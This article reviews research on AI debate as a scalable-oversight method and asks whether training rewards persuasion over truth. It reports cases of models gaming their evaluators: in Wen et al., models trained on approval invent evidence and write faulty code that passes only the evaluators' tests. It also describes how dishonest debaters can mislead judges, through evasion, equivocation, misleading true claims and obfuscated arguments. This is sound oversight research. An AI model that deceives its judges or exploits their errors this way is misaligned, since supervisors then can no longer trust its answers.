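# Whether debate training rewards persuasiveness over truth

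## How debate training works and where persuasion enters it

Debate training is a way of training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. Nobody looks up the right answer at any stage, so the reward depends on whether an argument convinced the judge.

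### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A simple program can grade a sum with a known result, but people usually have to grade an essay or a piece of advice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the scores. Irving and colleagues point out that this works even for tasks the rater could not perform herself, such as making a robot do a backflip, as long as she recognises a good performance. The method stops working when she cannot tell a good output from a bad one by examining it.

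In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used standard methods to train small language models, some to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Depending on the set-up, training raised the share of outputs the evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share that were correct. In one of the passage experiments, the evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. The question-answering models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

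The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the figures are little evidence of how large the effect is in later systems. But the mechanism, in which training on a score that tracks approval increases approval, is more general.

Debate is meant to help the supervisor by providing an assistant with a motive to find fault. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI safety via debate*, which accompanied the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not do the experts' work, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

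### One round of training

The post illustrates the game with a question about holidays. The debaters are Alice and Bob, and a round has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question: what is the best place to go on vacation?
2. Each states an answer. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali. The rules would also let them give the same answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice says that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.
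4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Each debater's objective is to maximise its probability of winning.

An algorithm then updates the debaters so that whatever won becomes a little more likely next time. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides, so the opponent gets stronger as the model improves. Programs for Go and chess had reached superhuman strength that way.

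The debate is optional after training, because the arguments exist to improve the answers. When a user asks a question, the model can stop after step 2.

### Where truth could enter

The reward in step 5 depends only on the verdict, so truth plays no direct part in it. Suppose that expedited passport service really takes six weeks, which makes Bob's sentence false. If neither Alice nor the judge knows better, Bob gets the same reward that he would have gotten for a true statement. Training therefore strengthens true and false arguments equally if they convince the judge equally often.

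So truth can only matter earlier, by changing the verdict. It might do so at step 2 if true answers are easier to defend, because a model that learns from its wins and losses will then drift towards giving them. Irving and colleagues stress that their rules force nobody to lie, since the debaters choose their own answers. Truth might also matter at step 3, if Alice knows the real waiting time and says so, or at step 4, if the judge knows something about passports. The paper's sample instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing," but a judge who follows it still rewards what she believes to be true.

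All of these methods depend on the judge, and in some cases none of them works. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where no debate about whether it shows heads or tails can help. At some point the judge needs evidence that the debaters cannot fake, or a claim simple enough for her to assess. The proposal also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

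Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could settle on statements that sound consistent but are false. They kept debate competitive and acknowledged the worry under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They added that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool its reward function, which is a fair point but doesn't make debate any safer.

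In 2018 the danger was hypothetical because language models could barely hold a conversation. In four experiments with 6,923 people, researchers have since found that AI systems are reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). The advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

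Persuasive skill would be harmless if it worked much better for true claims than for false ones. The truth advantage is how much more often a debater of fixed skill wins when it defends the true answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to this by having AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. They found no consistent truth advantage. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, although arguing against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes of mind. Unlike in a debate, the models had no opponent in these conversations.

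### Judges, critics and consultants

Experiments seldom follow the 2018 design to the letter, and each departure has a name that recurs in the literature.

The most common departure concerns the judge, which is now often an existing AI model. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. They thought this model could be weaker than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They sampled the judge eight times per debate and averaged the votes. If six of the eight went to one side, that side received 0.75 and the other 0.25. The judge did not change during training,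 so the debaters could keep encountering any mistake it made regularly.

That study also gave the debaters different jobs. A proposer answers the question, and a critic then attacks or assesses the answer. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. Separate roles suit open-ended questions, on which two debaters free to choose their answers would often give the same one. But the critic no longer chooses a side, as it could in the 2018 design, so a critic who honestly agrees with a correct answer can expect to lose.

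Other experiments assign both sides in advance, one debater to the true answer and one to a false answer. They often also let the debaters see evidence hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. This information gap simulates a future in which AI systems know things that their supervisors don't. The simulation is imperfect because AI systems could also surpass their supervisors in ways other than knowledge, and because most real disputes lack evidence as firm as a verified quotation.

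Michael and colleagues also introduced the usual comparison, consultancy. A single debater, with no opponent, argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. They designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a supervisor has only the advice of an expert who may be lying. In training experiments, the equivalent is a proposer whose answers go to the judge without a critic's response.

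Finally, many studies do without training altogether, because it is expensive. They use best-of-N: sample N outputs from a model and keep the one that the judge, or a model imitating the judge, scores highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used the method in 2026 to study debate, worked out how strongly it tilts a model towards what the judge likes. Take a pool of 50 answers, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (worst) to 50 (best). Best-of-10 selects the answer with rank r with probability

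(r/50)¹⁰ − ((r − 1)/50)¹⁰.

For the top answer this comes to about 18%, compared with 2% for a random pick. Answers the judge favours become far more common, whether its reasons are good or bad. Best-of-N cannot show a trick that carries over from question to question, but reinforcement learning might find such a trick and apply it everywhere.

### Persuasiveness, judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

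When somebody reports that debate "works", the claim may concern any of three quantities.

Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the judge's verdict. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) proposed this measure in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* for settings without an answer key, because it doesn't require one. They have each debater argue both sides and average the results, since some answers are easier to defend. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the true answer. Proposer accuracy is how often the trained proposer's own answers are true, regardless of the verdict. Proposer accuracy matters most to someone who will use the model after training, when there may be no debate and no judge.

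The three can differ. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a proposer answers 100 questions, a critic replies to each answer, and a judge accepts or rejects the answer.

| | True answers (proposer accuracy) | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Proposer's wins (persuasiveness) | Correct verdicts (judge accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
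| After training, if the proposer learns to bluff | 50 | 48 | 32 | 80 | 66 |
| After training, if the critic learns to bluff | 70 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 70 |

When the proposer learns to bluff, it wins 20 more verdicts but gives 10 fewer true answers. When the critic learns to bluff, the proposer wins less often and the judge makes more mistakes, but the proposer's answers improve. Judge accuracy is similar in both cases (66 and 70), although a developer would welcome only the second.

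Both outcomes involve judge hacking, which means winning more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors, without being right more often. The bluffing critic now wins 50 verdicts, up from 40, even though the proposer makes fewer real mistakes for it to point out. Half of those 50 wins are against true answers.

It may seem odd that answers can improve under a judge who is getting worse. Arcadia Alignment explains why they can: the judge only has to give a signal that is informative on average. Write p for the proposer's accuracy, a for the chance that the judge accepts a true answer and b for the chance that she accepts a false one. The proposer's expected reward is then

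pa + (1 − p)b.

If a and b stay fixed, the reward rises with p at the rate a − b, the truth advantage in this game. With the bluffing critic, a is about 64% and b about 17%, so a true answer still gets far more reward than a false one, and training continues to push towards truth.

The formula also shows how training can reward persuasion. The reward rises when p rises, but it also rises when b does, meaning that the proposer's false answers have become more convincing. The training algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two, so it reinforces whichever is easier to learn. If b grows faster than a, the gap between them shrinks, which weakens the incentive to find true answers. In the table, the gap falls from 58 percentage points before training to 32 with the bluffing proposer.

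When people use debate only to help a judge decide, the debaters don't learn from the verdicts, so they aren't being trained to persuade. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) had copies of one AI model debate scientific and technological topics and compared judges' answers before and after. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results for AI judges were mixed. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., 2026) tested debate as an aid to spotting sabotaged research and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone. Both studies measured judge accuracy. A successful bluff in this setting leads one judge to get one question wrong, but when the verdict is also the reward, it makes the same bluff more likely in later rounds.

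## The argument that truth wins debates and the argument that rhetoric does

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, so it could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

A false statement has to fit with everything the judge can check, and the opponent chooses where the judge looks. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge sees only their messages and any rectangles they draw, but each player may reveal one pixel of the photograph, and nobody can fake its colour.

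Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit that, so he says the green is a blade of grass on a lawn where a dog is playing. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each answer Bob gives is another claim he has to defend, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Players who knew the game found lying extremely difficult, though the team ran no formal experiment.

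The rules of the 2018 design also favour the side that refutes, because it only has to expose a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments. Speakers in competitive debating lose marks for any opposing argument they leave unanswered.

This kind of narrowing down can settle questions that are much too big for the judge. Say Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob makes her split the count at 500. If she gives the correct figure of 95 for the lower half, she has to claim 74 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds she is claiming that one particular number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and that one number, and doubling the range would add just one more round.

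Irving and colleagues use a version of this example to introduce a general result. With perfect players and a judge who can do only quick calculations, a debate of manageable length can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only inspects an answer and the evidence for it can settle only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and no AI system debates perfectly.

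A separate argument is that rhetoric won't decide debates in self-play, because any trick of presentation that helps Alice is equally available to Bob. If a confident tone impresses the judge, both will learn to sound confident, and the verdict will depend on the evidence instead. Bob can also warn the judge when Alice quotes something out of context. But as the 2018 paper acknowledges, this only works if the debaters are equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute.

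The paper's one quantitative test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. Two debaters that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest debater won 85.2% of games.

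A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves for both sides, so the liar could find and exploit the judge's mistakes. But the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change that digit during the game, the honest side's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but in the debates they clustered on eights and nines. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that these lies succeeded because the honest debater had no way to refute them. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't show a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

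### When the judge misses the refutation

A refutation helps only if the judge recognises it. The 2018 paper's long section on reasons to worry already contains much of what critics say about this problem.

Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is familiar, puts a truth that looks implausible at a disadvantage. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues expected skilled debaters to learn to influence this bias, but they didn't know whether it is easier to reduce, which would help, or to amplify, which would hurt.

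They also doubted that judges would understand the debates. In a dispute about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, Alice might say that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and Bob might reply that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. A judge who knows none of the terms might still manage the last step of the debate, because she can see that a conclusion follows from three premises without knowing what a functor is. They admitted that this would leave readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, or the judge might follow any three statements in a row but lose track of the argument over a hundred.

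Some conclusions also depend on many weak considerations at once, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. A debater can summarise all the evidence and invite the opponent to attack any part of the summary, but this works cleanly only when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Otherwise, the correct method of weighing them may be unfamiliar to the judge, and the debater would first have to convince her that it is sound, which could be impossible. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one weak one may also still believe the moving one after the opponent has shown the weak one to be misleading, although under the rules one exposed flaw is enough to lose the debate.

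As remedies, the paper suggested majority votes among judges, more weight for people who judge well, better instructions, and practice. It presented its mathematical result as a sign that judges need only reach some threshold of ability, after which the debaters' skill becomes the limit. It left open whether people are above that threshold. It treated debates that end in an honest admission of ignorance as a minor problem, but said that "successful lies could be disastrous."

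### How to mislead with true statements

A dishonest debater can also make things up, while an honest one has to work with the facts. The extra material is less of an advantage than it seems, because each invention gives the opponent something to refute, though a dishonest debater doesn't have to invent anything.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a mathematical model in which debaters never lie about facts. The world is a long list of facts, and in every round each debater reveals one of them. The judge knows in advance how likely each fact is and updates her beliefs correctly on each one she hears. Her only mistake is to ignore why the debaters chose to reveal those facts rather than others.

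Truth wins if the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because the honest debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone and nothing the opponent adds will change the answer. But if there is even one more relevant fact than there are rounds, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

For example, suppose the question is whether a lottery ticket matches all eleven winning numbers, each between 1 and 100, and that it does. In ten rounds, the honest debater reveals ten matches, while the opponent says nothing relevant. The judge, reasoning correctly from what she has heard, gives the eleventh match a 1% chance and sides with the dishonest debater. Debaters who foresee this will both say that the ticket doesn't match, because the best strategy in this model is to give the answer the judge will end up believing.

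Kovařík and Carey describe two more ways for such debates to fail. If the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of facts are true, every new fact can flip the judge's opinion, and whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an alarming problem that has a good answer. The honest debater needs a round or more to answer it, and the dishonest one then raises another, until time runs out.

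They derive a warning sign that a developer could use without an answer key: if swapping the order of the speakers changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking truth. An unchanged outcome is less informative, because a false answer can win regardless of who speaks last, as it does in the lottery debate.

Some of their results are more encouraging. When each fact matters only half as much as the one before, debates get close to the right answer long before all the facts are revealed. But their judge is an ideal reasoner in almost every respect. They left biased judges to later work, noting that with such judges, the failures they had constructed as worst cases might become normal.

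### What happens without an opponent

Training keeps finding new tricks for a dishonest debater to use, whereas the discussion so far has assumed a fixed set. Irving, who is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence, gave an example from the board game Go in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A program that trains only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad Go player, because it learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. He said the same happens with reward functions in general if the optimisation goes on long enough. Self-play keeps debaters from training against a weak opponent, but they can still learn to exploit a weak judge.

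Wen and colleagues measured how bad this gets with human evaluators and no opponent, in the experiments where approval rose much more than correctness. In one set-up, they scored the answers about passages with a model that imitated people judging the same kind of argument. In the other, they used a model of chatbot users' general preferences.

| | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before training | After | Evaluators' error rate, before training | After |
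|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, scores from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, scores from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The passage evaluators chose between two answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since they earned more for correct verdicts and used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

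Nobody had told the models to deceive. As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward made the models misleading, not the training algorithm itself.

The programming results are the most concrete. The pilot study had shown that evaluators usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. In one example, the model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests before training and only 26.8% after, but the later program passed every test the evaluators wrote. It was also harder to read, so they had little else to judge it by.

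An opponent could help a lot here, because a critic who finds a single input on which the program fails has shown that it is wrong, and the evaluator can run that input herself. The passages are a harder case for debate because, after training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. A critic might correctly identify such a fallacy and still fail to convince someone who had found the argument persuasive.

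### An illustration of when rhetoric cancels

The two arguments disagree about a quantity that a simple model can make explicit. The model is an invented illustration. Let t be the pull of the evidence towards the true answer, and let h and d be the rhetorical force of the honest and dishonest sides. Truth wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(t + h − d)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%.

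When the evidence favors truth by t = 1 and the two sides are equally skilled (h = d), truth wins 73% of the time. This holds at any level of skill, because the formula depends only on the gap between h and d. This is the simplest argument for debate. But if the dishonest side's skill rises by 1 more than the honest side's, that offsets the evidence and truth wins 50% of the time. If it rises by 2 more, truth wins 27% of the time.

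Using copies of the same model doesn't guarantee that h equals d, because some skills help only one side. Inventing a plausible statistic mainly helps a debater who has no real one, and exposing an invented statistic helps the opponent. Training improves both skills, and debate works if skill at exposing invented statistics keeps up with skill at inventing them.

Honest rhetoric also has to match dishonest rhetoric more closely as the debaters improve, because the same percentage gap lowers truth's chances more when both debaters are strong. Suppose dishonest rhetoric is always 10% more effective than honest rhetoric, and t stays at 1. Truth then wins 69% of the time when h is 2, 50% when h is 10, and 27% when h is 20.

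Rhetoric may already have a large effect compared with the evidence. In the last of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donation can't be true or false, so this is evidence of how far AI systems can move people, not of whether they move them towards the truth.

Supporters of debate can reply that t won't stay at 1 either, because better debaters should also be better at finding evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives this kind of optimistic reading of the experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which truthfulness rose as debaters got better at winning. If skill raises t faster than it raises d − h, stronger debaters make the judge more accurate.

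The model also shows what a debater learns when it can choose its answer. Take a question with one true answer and one false one. Let q be the probability that the true answer beats the false one, and let x be the share of the time that the model gives the true answer. In self-play the opponent gives it equally often, and when both give the same answer each has an even chance. A debater that gives the true answer then wins with probability

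x/2 + (1 − x)q,

and one that gives the false answer wins with probability

x(1 − q) + (1 − x)/2.

The difference between them is q − 1/2, whatever x is. If truth wins more than half the time, the true answer earns a higher reward even against an opponent who always lies, and the model drifts towards honesty. If truth wins less than half the time, lying earns more whatever the opponent does, and the model drifts towards lying.

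Suppose that each round of training adds (q − 1/2)/10 to the log-odds of the true answer, log(x/(1 − x)). After about 200 rounds, a model that starts at an even split will give the true answer 99% of the time if q = 73%, or the false answer 99% of the time if q = 27%. Even q = 51% leads to 99% true answers, but only after about 4,600 rounds.

So debate training can work even if the judge is often wrong, as long as she is right more often than not on each kind of question the model can tell apart. A good average can hide an exception. Suppose the honest side wins 80% of debates on nine kinds of question and 30% on a tenth, with each kind equally common. The average is 75%, but a model that recognises the tenth kind will learn to answer it falsely. The digit experiment had a similar pattern. The honest side had a high win rate overall, but there was a cluster of successful lies about eights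 and nines.

### Debaters that are less than perfect

The illustration holds the debaters' skill fixed while their answers change, but in real training their skill would change too. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could result. Both debaters learn to be honest. With no lies left to refute, they forget how to refute them, which lowers h in the model. Then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can have the debaters practise against earlier versions of themselves, which sometimes prevents such cycles.

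Another problem is that the case for honesty assumes optimal play, which real debaters will only approach. The authors hoped that debaters near the optimum would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument." When only winning counts, a debater that expects to lose may have reason to gamble on a misleading claim, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. Graded scores would make this less attractive, because a failed bluff would score lower than an ordinary narrow defeat.

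Irving's view has become more guarded since 2018. He told 80,000 Hours that no current method for scalable oversight definitely works at scale, and that researchers can't yet prove that one would work even in a toy setting. One obstacle he named is that an argument can be so large and complicated that neither debater can find the flaw in it, which lets a false claim win. He knows of no good solution, and he expects any form of scalable oversight to be vulnerable, not just debate. He has not given up on the approach, and Resolution is looking for versions that avoid such obstacles.

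He also warned against reading too much into experiments with current models, whose accuracy falls after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. The theoretical case for debate depends on long exchanges in which each reply narrows the dispute, and even the small example with the primes below 1,000 needs about ten rounds.

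## Debates between people about physics problems at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Irving had people play the debaters, because people can keep up the long exchanges that the theory calls for. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a search for rules under which a physicist, judged by a layperson, would earn more by giving correct answers. They hoped to train AI systems with the same rules.

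Each debate had a judge who couldn't solve the problem and two debaters who understood it. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest. The other defended a clearly worse answer and tried hard to win. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a good grasp of the concepts. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

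The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and that no single decisive argument could settle. They gave up on a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. They also had trouble with several other questions because, in preparing the dishonest side, they noticed that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had seen no arguments or only one side's. The workers rushed, but the debates were also unreliable with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging. So the team dropped the comparison and aimed for debates in which judges would find the correct answer more than 90%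 of the time, in at most ten minutes, and dishonest debaters would feel that lying was a fundamental handicap. They ran debates, looked at how the dishonest side was winning, wrote a rule to prevent it and tried again.

### Dodging the question

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often won by refusing to commit to a clear position. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying density" meant, and then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. The judge now had two open questions to keep track of, and the dishonest debater had used up a turn without committing to anything. Many debates ended with both sides repeating their most compelling points.

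The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Both debaters back their positions at the same time with two to four short claims, and then each objects to the other's. Bob must either concede an objection, which adds it to his own argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Changing the subject no longer helps Bob, because he must either accept a damaging point or risk losing the debate over it.

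But somebody has to choose which objection to pursue. If that person is picked at random, Bob can raise the same question every time he is picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chooses. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained why this hurts only the dishonest side. A judge listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which mistake is real, but the physicists can. Alice can choose several times, because she will reach Bob's mistake and win back more points than she lost. If Alice has made no mistake, Bob never recovers the points he loses by choosing.

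### True claims that mislead

Bob could also break the problem down in the wrong way and then say only true things. Barnes and colleagues describe this in general terms, but the ice cube problem shows how it might happen. Bob says that part of the bubble lies below the waterline, that it takes up space there, and that the air escapes when the ice melts. These claims are all true, but they suggest that the water level will fall because they leave out the ice above the waterline, which also melts and makes up the difference. If Alice attacks Bob's claims one by one, she finds nothing false, and the judge keeps using Bob's breakdown of the problem.

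The team noticed that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the dishonest argument than when they made their own case. So the team had both debaters make a positive case at the same time, before either attacked the other's. Alice can then put an explanation based on weight next to Bob's story about space. Barnes and Christiano also added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. Alice can choose to debate that question, and Bob then has to defend the step from his true claims to his false conclusion.

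This protects the verdict but not necessarily everything else the judge concludes from a debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a mathematical version of debate in which a debater slants its reports slightly. The slant is too small to change who wins, but it gives the judge information about some other matter, and the total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for slants that persist from round to round, which limits how much a debater can do this but does not prevent it entirely.

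### Ambiguous words and false confidence

The new structure made another trick easier. When a round isolates one claim, the judge loses the context that shows what its words mean. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, Bob, the dishonest debater, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together, or the ice alone. If Alice attacks the step from displacement to spilling, Bob can say he meant the ice and the air together. If she attacks the claim that displacement increases, he can say he meant only the ice, more of which is now under water. Neither meaning makes both halves of the argument true, but Alice has only 250 characters to explain that to a judge who finds displacement confusing.

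Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would be far too many. The team settled on cross-examination, which relies on developers being able to copy an AI system. They save a copy of Bob at the moment he makes a statement, and Alice can question it later. She asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument she plans to attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning.

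- If it says "only the ice", she attacks the conclusion that the water spills over.
- If it says "the ice and the air", she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If it gives different answers when she repeats the question, she shows the judge the contradiction.

If the copy refuses to answer, Alice can quote the refusal. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. A contradiction is very damaging because the team told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a single proven lie should decide the debate. Barnes and colleagues worried that this instruction might work less well in training. If both debaters lie, as they might early on, the judge may not reliably favour the one who lies less, and training would then not reward honesty.

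In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Human debaters can only approximate cross-examination. The team suggested having a teammate who had seen only the start of the debate answer the question, or going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer was surprising.

Simply declaring a winner could also reward false confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 98% while Bob says 99.99%. Bob's answer looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano fix this by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Bob then beats Alice by about 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses to her by about 5.3 when it is false. Over a hundred such claims, he gains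 about 2 points on her and loses about 10.6.

### Errors that nobody can find

One problem remained despite all these rules. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake, so she didn't know what to challenge when arguing the honest side. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know it contains an error but neither knows where.

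They also describe how Bob can defend a false claim F. He picks a related claim A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps must be false, but nobody knows which. He supports each step with two more in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and a judge who checks a step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

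Bob can win without rhetorical skill, because the false step in his long argument is hard to find. Even a patient, unbiased judge who can check any step correctly will find that nearly every step she looks at is sound. Rewriting the argument in plain language wouldn't make the false step easier to find. Alice can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but Bob can say the same about a long argument of hers that is entirely correct. The judge must therefore either trust long arguments and accept Bob's false answer, or distrust them and reject Alice's true one. She could settle the matter by checking every step, but that would remove most of the reason for having a debate.

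Researchers still treat this as a central problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names it as the primary way debate could fail to give the same result as checking the whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true, without having to find the error. The side making the argument earns points by showing which estimates are too high or too low. If neither side can find the error, a dishonest argument earns little on average. Some correct arguments lose too, because an honest debater can count on winning only with an argument that still holds when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's blog post about the protocol, Barnes wrote that she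 didn't think it solved the examples from 2020.

### How much informal debates can show

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, and that "fiddling around" was closer. The write-ups don't report how often the honest side won with or without each rule, so we can't tell how much any of the rules helped. The people who designed the rules also took part in the debates, and they could only imitate the copying of debaters that cross-examination depends on.

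A few debates can be enough to find a weakness in the rules. If a person can beat a careful judge by shifting the meaning of "iceberg", an AI system trained to win might discover the same trick. Showing that a rule is safe is much harder, because the next debater may be cleverer. To put the team's rules under more pressure, Barnes advertised in August 2020 for people good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The judges were screened online workers, who had five minutes for the final round. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Even if a rule held up, it would have been tested only against human debaters.

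The evidence on obfuscated arguments is weaker than their prominence in the later literature suggests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and that debates in some settings probably tend to end up there. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan that the team had not robustly shown that people can construct such arguments at will. She said they had come up with a number of them, looked them over and found them convincing. In her 2025 comments she added that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

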